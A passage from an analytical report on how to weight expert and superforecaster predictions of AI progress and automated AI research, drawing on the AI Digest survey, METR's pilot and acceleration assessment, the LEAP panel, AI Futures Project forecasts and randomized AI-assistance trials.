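The AI Digest survey asked much more about AI than the tournament did, but covered only one year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. About half of the survey was about benchmarks related to AI research, so its questions are more like seed questions for an intelligence explosion than most of the tournament's were.

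The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the 50% point at 2047.

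| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
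| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

METR designed RE-Bench to measure progress towards automating AI research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. The forecast of 1.1 was very close to the outcome, but that outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Stronger models that nobody tested might have scored higher.

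The FrontierMath median was accurate partly because of when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors partly cancelled out, so the median would have been further off if more people had answered early.

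Forecasters did worst on revenue. The starting figure on the form was out of date, because the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many people expected revenue to only double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives just $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of the ranges that people were 80% sure of included the true figure, compared with 87% on RE-Bench, so the same group can look overconfident on one question and cautious on another.

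### Similar accuracy from people with short and long timelines

Epoch AI found that, in forecasting the benchmarks related to AI research, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored −0.014 on average and those who expected it later scored 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference was tiny, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Weighting people by accuracy would hardly have changed the combined forecast for HLMI.

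As in the tournament, this could mean that long-run beliefs are mostly unrelated to short-run forecasting skill, or that the test was too weak to detect a link. It had more participants than the tournament but only five benchmarks. The sample also left out most of the range of opinion. Someone who expected HLMI in 2035 counted as having a long timeline, although many AI researchers would have called that early.

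There is also reason to expect no relationship. People with shorter timelines did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, but two people can agree on the scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. They disagree largely about whether benchmark progress brings AI much closer to doing real jobs. A score above the human reference on RE-Bench does not resolve that disagreement, because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines.

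Some people who expect an early and rapid takeoff have forecast well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These results are good evidence against dismissing such people as fantasists, but they are not a representative sample, because the project listed only staff who agreed to share their names. All three also overestimated progress on the benchmark where they did worst.

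### Cotra's third place and her forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey. On January 14, 2026, she published forecasts for the coming year, including one for METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that an AI system completes about half the time. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

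In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Her original median implied a little more than two doublings in 2026, and her new guess more than four. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but Cotra also cited AI agents that had built web browsers and other large programs.

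Cotra's third place out of 421 was partly luck, since only ten of the survey's questions had clear outcomes. But even a highly skilled forecaster could have made the same mistake. She had extended the trend and allowed for a possible acceleration, a sensible method close to what had worked in 2025. Her record showed that she could apply this method well, but nobody could tell from it whether the trend would hold.

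Other forecasters revised in the same direction. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had placed 41st, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost double its author's earlier estimate.

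An organiser who weights forecasters by their past scores should therefore also ask them for new forecasts. Combining Cotra's excellent 2025 score with her January forecast would have given extra weight to a view she had abandoned by March. Her willingness to say so publicly is a good sign, and forecasters who updated often also tended to be more accurate in the geopolitical tournaments.

Cotra's forecast for the longer-term question moved much less. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of the year, which some other forecasters thought a bit high. After February she still thought 10% was about right, because automating research would also require judgement and creativity that AI seemed to lack. Her forecast for software tasks had quadrupled while this one barely changed, so an error in the first need not imply an error in the second. *Artificial General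 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, but describes extending track-record methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

### Why weights cannot remove a shared error

If each forecast is the truth plus a shared error *b* plus a personal error, and the weights add up to 1, then the weighted average equals the truth plus *b* plus the weighted average of the personal errors. Changing the weights can reduce that last term but not *b*.

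Suppose the shared error is 10 percentage points, and each of five people also has an independent personal error that is typically 10 points. One person's forecast would typically be off by about 14 points, and the average of all five by about 11. More people or better weights could bring this closer to 10 but never below it. A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the individual answers, so no weights could move the invented panel's forecast of a threefold acceleration above B's 60% or below A's 10%.

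In practice, people usually share an error to different degrees, so weighting their forecasts can help. Moving all the weight from the superforecasters to the experts would have raised the average probability given to the four AI outcomes from 9.7% to 24.6%. All four outcomes happened, so this would have been a better forecast, though still a poor one. But choosing those weights in 2022 would have required knowing that the experts would do better on AI, even though the superforecasters had the stronger records.

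Later evidence suggests that the errors remained widespread. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, which described an unusually fast takeoff, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In other respects, progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

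If a panel's dates for AI milestones have usually been too late, an organiser could move its next dates earlier, but this would correct the same mistake twice if the forecasters had already adjusted. Todd writes that his forecasts improved after he corrected for two of his errors in late 2025, and Cotra and Kokotajlo have already moved theirs. Forecasters can also go quickly from expecting too little to expecting too much, as some did when they overestimated progress on FrontierMath after o3.

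A correction learned from one question may also fail on another. The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, but raising their carbon capture forecasts to correct for a general caution about technology would have made those forecasts worse. The same problem could arise with an intelligence explosion. Surprisingly fast progress on software tasks is a reason to expect AI to take over AI research sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the difficulty of research will then grow faster than the AI workforce.

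## Expert panels on the automation of AI research

Benchmark scores and company revenue are only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked people directly how fast AI will progress, first in a small pilot with METR and then through a large panel that answers new questions every month.

### The METR pilot

In August 2025 METR and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration, the same question the invented experts A, B and C have been answering.

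A threefold speedup is harder to achieve than it sounds, because effective compute grows by multiplication. In some two-year period before 2029, it would have to grow by the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Suppose it grew tenfold a year over those six years, a round number used for simple arithmetic. That is a millionfold increase, and matching it in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

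METR defines the growth between an old model and a new one as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the new model using the algorithms of the old model's time. It assumes the team has about three months to adapt those algorithms to the extra compute.

The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones.

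| Assumed milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI outperforms humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks | little change | little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | above 50% | some far more sceptical |

Success on month-long projects would shrink the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecasts of an acceleration. Their odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5, which means they think such success is about 2.5 times as likely if an acceleration is coming as if none is. The experts' median would hardly change, perhaps because they already expected AI to succeed at these projects. But a median can also stay the same when individuals change their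 forecasts in opposite directions. With ten people, the median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, so one or two people can shift it noticeably.

RE-Bench made little difference because many participants expected AI to master it by 2027 anyway. One suspected that companies would end up training their models to do well on it, even if unintentionally.

The superforecasters qualified through their accuracy in the IARPA tournament or on Good Judgment's public forecasting platform. METR invited the experts because they had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress. One of them had a doctorate in computer science. METR warns that this group does not represent AI experts in general.

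METR and the institute also asked participants some general-knowledge probability questions, and the institute's full write-up breaks down the forecasts by accuracy on those questions. With 18 participants, a correlation between accuracy and forecasts would have to be stronger than about 0.47 to be statistically significant. Even a correlation that strong might only reflect the difference between the groups, since the superforecasters had been selected for accuracy and gave lower forecasts. Within each group the threshold is higher, at 0.63 for the ten superforecasters and 0.71 for the eight experts. General-knowledge questions also make poor seed questions here, because someone who judges their own uncertainty about geography very well may know nothing about training runs.

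The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and doubted that AGI would transform energy use so quickly. A government with a good estimate of the probability of acceleration might therefore still not know how much to worry about it.

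### A monthly panel of 339 experts

The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which it plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel has 339 experts, chosen partly for their prominence, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Prominence helps experts get onto the panel but doesn't give their answers extra weight in LEAP's headline figures, which are mostly medians.

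Wave 4, in November and December 2025, was about AI research. The institute designed it around the idea that AI that improves AI could set off an explosion of capabilities, although several questions were about side effects, such as how many junior staff technology companies would hire. The most direct question was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

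Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI, in line with its earlier findings on other benchmarks. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute wrote the question, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three.

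With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The question also resolves on the best score any model achieves, which gives AI companies many chances to get lucky. Experts should have allowed for this, so the result still counts against their forecast, but it is weak evidence for ranking one expert above another.

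### AGI by 2050, if the panel agrees

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI in Wave 8 of its survey. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

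These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% overall. The experts also gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, or about 60% overall, so their overall forecast reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

The same wave covered METR's time horizon at 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a task takes a human. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time, and it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. The best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

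| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they may have answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied. The superforecasters' answers were more consistent.

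On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already nearly matched the experts' forecast for December. Late respondents could have seen the result, which complicates scoring the answers.

LEAP's main advantage over one-off surveys is that the same people answer repeatedly, so changes in the results are less likely to come from changes in who took part. In Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much,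 which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

### Questions that the panel itself will answer

Some LEAP questions will resolve based on the panel's future opinion. In the AGI question, panelists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's members will one day agree that AGI exists. The institute can score these forecasts even though no measurement could show that AGI has arrived. This method also improves on reciprocal scoring, where people predict one another's forecasts before the event, because a future panel will have seen what AI can do.

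But people then have to forecast both AI progress and how the panel will judge it. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, but that experts will argue about it for a decade, should answer 2045. The panel also has to exist when the forecasts are judged. A three-year study will be long over by 2050, so the institute would have to extend it or assemble a new panel.

Another question of this kind caused a public dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The original version of its *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers as probabilities and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

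A percentage of panelists is different from a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *q*. If it happens, they expect a share *s* of the panel to recognise it; otherwise, they expect a share *t* to choose "rapid" anyway. The share they should expect is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*t*.

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, with *s* = 80% and *t* = 15%, should answer 21.5%. A second forecaster who gives it a 30% chance but expects a stubborn panel, with *s* = 65% and *t* = 3%, should answer 21.6%. Their answers are almost identical, although the second forecaster thinks rapid progress is three times as likely.

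In November 2025, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated and did not remind them what they were estimating. If so, some answers are probabilities and others are shares, and nobody can tell which are which. The institute corrected the wording in its report and post but maintained that the major findings stood. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored, so that respondents' beliefs about AI would not be mixed up with their beliefs about the panel.

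The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 10% chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity if progress by 2030 was rapid, and a 2% chance if it was slow. Those forecasts do not depend on the disputed question, but anyone who combined them into an overall risk by giving the rapid scenario a weight of 23% would carry the error into that estimate.

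Questions with precise outside criteria can go wrong in a different way. Wave 9 also included a question on when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the models were already out, so a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to step in soon got no credit.

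Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's post on Wave 5 called superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating its forecasting benchmark, when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that question, but its complaint is another reason to check the wording of a LEAP question before using its headline number.

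### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of these forecasts predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The assessment deserves weight because of METR's access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

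METR relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared progress since October 2025 with earlier progress.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

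METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but much of the evidence for AI's contribution to it is secret.

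If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than the figure of two suggests. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments has not increased, labour must rise by a factor of nine, the square of the threefold speed-up.

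Cotra gets a factor of four to nine, depending on the assumptions. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which fits her estimate surprisingly well.

The match is less reassuring than it looks because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how much researchers need compute, the same issue that produced opposite answers in Whitfill and Wu's data. Staff reports are also weak evidence. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

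A randomised experiment would avoid relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same piece of training code run faster. This design can measure how much more one model helps than another on a single well-defined task, but not how much a whole company's research has sped up, which also depends on how people choose projects and share chips.

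Anthropic and outside experts have interpreted the evidence differently. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

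Cotra's opinion deserves some extra weight because she came third in the AI Digest survey. But she had not seen the redacted evidence, and she works at METR, although not on this project.

A doubling of pace would not resolve the pilot's threefold question as "yes". If the year to October 2026 ran at twice the old pace, the following year would have to run at four times the old pace for the two to average three times. A window covering 2027 and 2028 would also have to average three times the old pace. The comparison is loose, because METR measured one company's benchmark scores against its recent past, while the pilot's question concerns effective compute and uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. METR's result still makes the superforecasters' 8% look rather low.

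### The revised forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published the new forecasts that put full automation of AI research in 2027. The forecast milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

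They estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR measured an increase from 1 to 1.9, and taking 80% of that increase gives about the same figure. They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the simulated futures that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |
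| Extending AI's recent improvement in research judgement, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the degree of automation that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent because all of them use data about Anthropic. If METR's figure for all developers were right, the same calculation would give an AI speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.7. The first method is especially sensitive to errors because it treats an uncertain estimate as fact and discards every simulated future that doesn't match it. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates moved later.

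The new evidence surprised the forecasters. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the speed-up is real, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. Many other forecasters would probably have done even worse, but the sharp revision makes it hard to treat the project's latest dates as settled.

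The project's longer record is mixed, though better than most. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted much of what followed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a slightly garbled history of the years since, and notes that Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is recommending colleagues. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, and the model that followed it was too slow. Published errors in both directions are more useful to an organiser weighting forecasters than their fame is.

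Nine days after the project's update, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had reached it independently. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines. If that report is wrong, the forecasters who changed their minds because of it will be wrong too.

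The gap between these forecasts and LEAP's is very large, and different definitions do not explain it. The AI Futures Project gives AI a substantial chance of outperforming top experts before 2028, even though that milestone is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, which only has to beat 90% of professionals. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that most panelists agree could delay its date by some years, but hardly by two decades. Timing explains some of the rest, because LEAP's panel answered about six months before METR's assessment. The institute could measure the effect of timing by asking the same people again.

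Selection probably matters too. People join the AI Futures Project because they take an early intelligence explosion seriously, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers who joined for other reasons. LEAP therefore better represents what experts in general believe. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters have followed the question more closely and have a public record on it, which is a reason to give them more weight than an average panelist, at least on technical progress.

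Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this advantage does not extend much further. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. People who forecast AI well did so largely by taking steady trends seriously, and there are few such trends in politics. The project's dates for 2027 are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much, so an unconditional forecast also requires an estimate of how likely such a slowdown is. The project's technical record is little reason to give its views on that question extra weight.

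## How a survey on recursive self-improvement could weight its experts

LEAP's experts expect AGI in about 2050, while the AI Futures Project gives AI a substantial chance of outperforming top experts before 2028. No published study has scored both groups on the same questions, so nobody knows which forecasts AI research better. Researchers could find out with a new survey. They have already tried most of the necessary steps, usually in another field. The last column of the table lists proposals that nobody appears to have tested.

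| Step | Who has tried it | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Write target questions that can resolve | METR, in its pilot | Asking about the pace in successive years |
| Recruit by several routes | LEAP | A fixed number of places for each route |
| Ask 15 to 20 seed questions | Cooke's expert panels | Seed questions about AI research |
| Collect percentiles and score them | Cooke's expert panels | Checking the weights across different kinds of question |
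| Publish several combined forecasts | The ice-sheet panel, with equal and performance weights | Adding reputation weights |
| Update the weights as questions resolve | The Good Judgment Project | Doing so for a target that may take years to resolve |

### Target questions and participants

The organiser should write the target questions first, because the seed questions have to resemble them. METR's question about a threefold acceleration is a good starting point, but growth in effective compute is awkward to estimate. One expert might expect hundredfold growth in two years and another a millionfold. Hanea and Nane recommend a logarithmic scale when answers span four orders of magnitude or more. It would be simpler to ask how many years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, will fit into the fastest two-year period before 2029. An answer of 2 means no acceleration, and 6 means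 a threefold one. If experts give percentiles for this number, the organiser can read the probability of a threefold acceleration off the combined forecast.

Another target could help distinguish an explosion from a single speed-up. Experts would estimate how many years of progress at the old pace will fit into the year to October 2027, and then into the year to October 2028. An expert who answers 2.5 both times expects AI to make research faster without each gain speeding up the next, while one who answers 2.5 and then 5 expects progress to keep accelerating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two markers that could also become targets: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. For each target, the organiser has to say in advance who will judge the answer,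 when, and from what evidence.

A panel of 60 could have 15 places each for randomly chosen AI paper authors, laboratory staff, eminent researchers and people with strong forecasting records. Fixed places would prevent the most enthusiastic group from dominating, as the AGI conference attendees did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Filling the random places could take many invitations. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and at that rate the organiser would have to email 750 authors to recruit 15. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 100 emails would be enough, but that survey took about 16 minutes and this one would take hours. Paying people helps. METR paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200 each, and paying the whole panel that much would cost $12,000 per round.

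An AI company should not organise the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, though it also says the laboratories can best track how much of their own research AI is doing. The panel should therefore include laboratory staff, but they shouldn't choose the questions.

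### Two trials that surprised the experts

Good seed questions have answers that the experts cannot look up. Such questions can come from finished studies whose results are not yet published, and researchers have already collected forecasts for two such studies of AI assistance.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. Economists and machine learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and predicted how AI would change the time the tasks took.

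| Group | Average forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less time | 26% to 56% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less time | 20% to 56% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less time | – |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less time | – |
| Result | 19% more time | – |

None of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown. The programmers still believed after the trial that AI had helped them. Their forecasts contained some useful information, though, because AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

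The outside experts could earn up to $50 for accuracy, which gave them a reason to be careful. Becker and colleagues asked them for the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, and reduced the payment according to the squared error. The true ratio was about 0.84. Someone who expected AI to cut the time by 38% had in effect answered 1.61 and earned about $20, while someone who expected no effect earned about $49. Over a quarter of each group predicted a cut of more than about 46% and earned nothing.

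The experts gave only single best guesses, which cannot show whether they were overconfident. If they had given percentiles, an expert whose median was 35% less time could still have had a range wide enough to include a 19% slowdown. The question would then have distinguished the experts by how much uncertainty they allowed for, even though almost all of them were wrong in the same direction.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR is now redesigning the study.

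An organiser who treated the first trial as a test of who understands AI would therefore have marked down the optimists shortly before the evidence began to shift in their favour. The result is a fair test only of forecasts about how early-2025 tools would affect these programmers on these tasks. The second trial also shows that a study can develop problems after experts have forecast its result. The organiser should state beforehand whether such a question will resolve on the published number or be discarded.

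*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the other trial, which took place in a biology laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of the time. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

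In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast these results. The median forecast for the group with language models was 27%, about five times too high. Superforecasters said 16% and virologists 40%, with biosecurity experts in between. The differences were not statistically significant, so they only hint that forecasting skill mattered more than knowledge of viruses.

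With so few successes, the result can count heavily against someone who was sure the rate would be 40%, but it can hardly distinguish a forecast of 5% from one of 10%. If the true success rate with language models had been 10%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would still have occurred about 11% of the time.

Parry and colleagues then did on a small scale what a survey on recursive self-improvement would have to do. They scored everyone's percentiles on 12 questions with known answers, picked out the most accurate fifth, and looked at those 15 people's forecasts on an unresolved question. Ten of them were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median probability of a large disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The difference is small, given that the middle half of all the answers ran from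 0.005% to 1%.

Seed questions have to resemble the target closely. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. An expert who expected a large benefit would have scored very well on that study and very poorly on Active Site's, although both concerned novices using AI for biology. In AI research, too, a benchmark score is a weak guide to what a whole research team will achieve.

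The direction of the errors matters even more when choosing seed questions. Experts underestimated AI on benchmarks, in both the existential risk tournament and LEAP, but overestimated it in these two trials. Seed questions drawn only from benchmarks would therefore favour people who expect rapid progress, and questions drawn only from trials would favour sceptics, so an organiser could decide the result without meaning to. The safest course is to fix the mix of questions before anyone answers, and to publish it.

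### Conditional trees

Interviews can help find questions that bear on the target. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. These events form a tree, with one branch for the person's probability of extinction if an event happens and another for their probability if it does not.

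McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. For each question, eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer.

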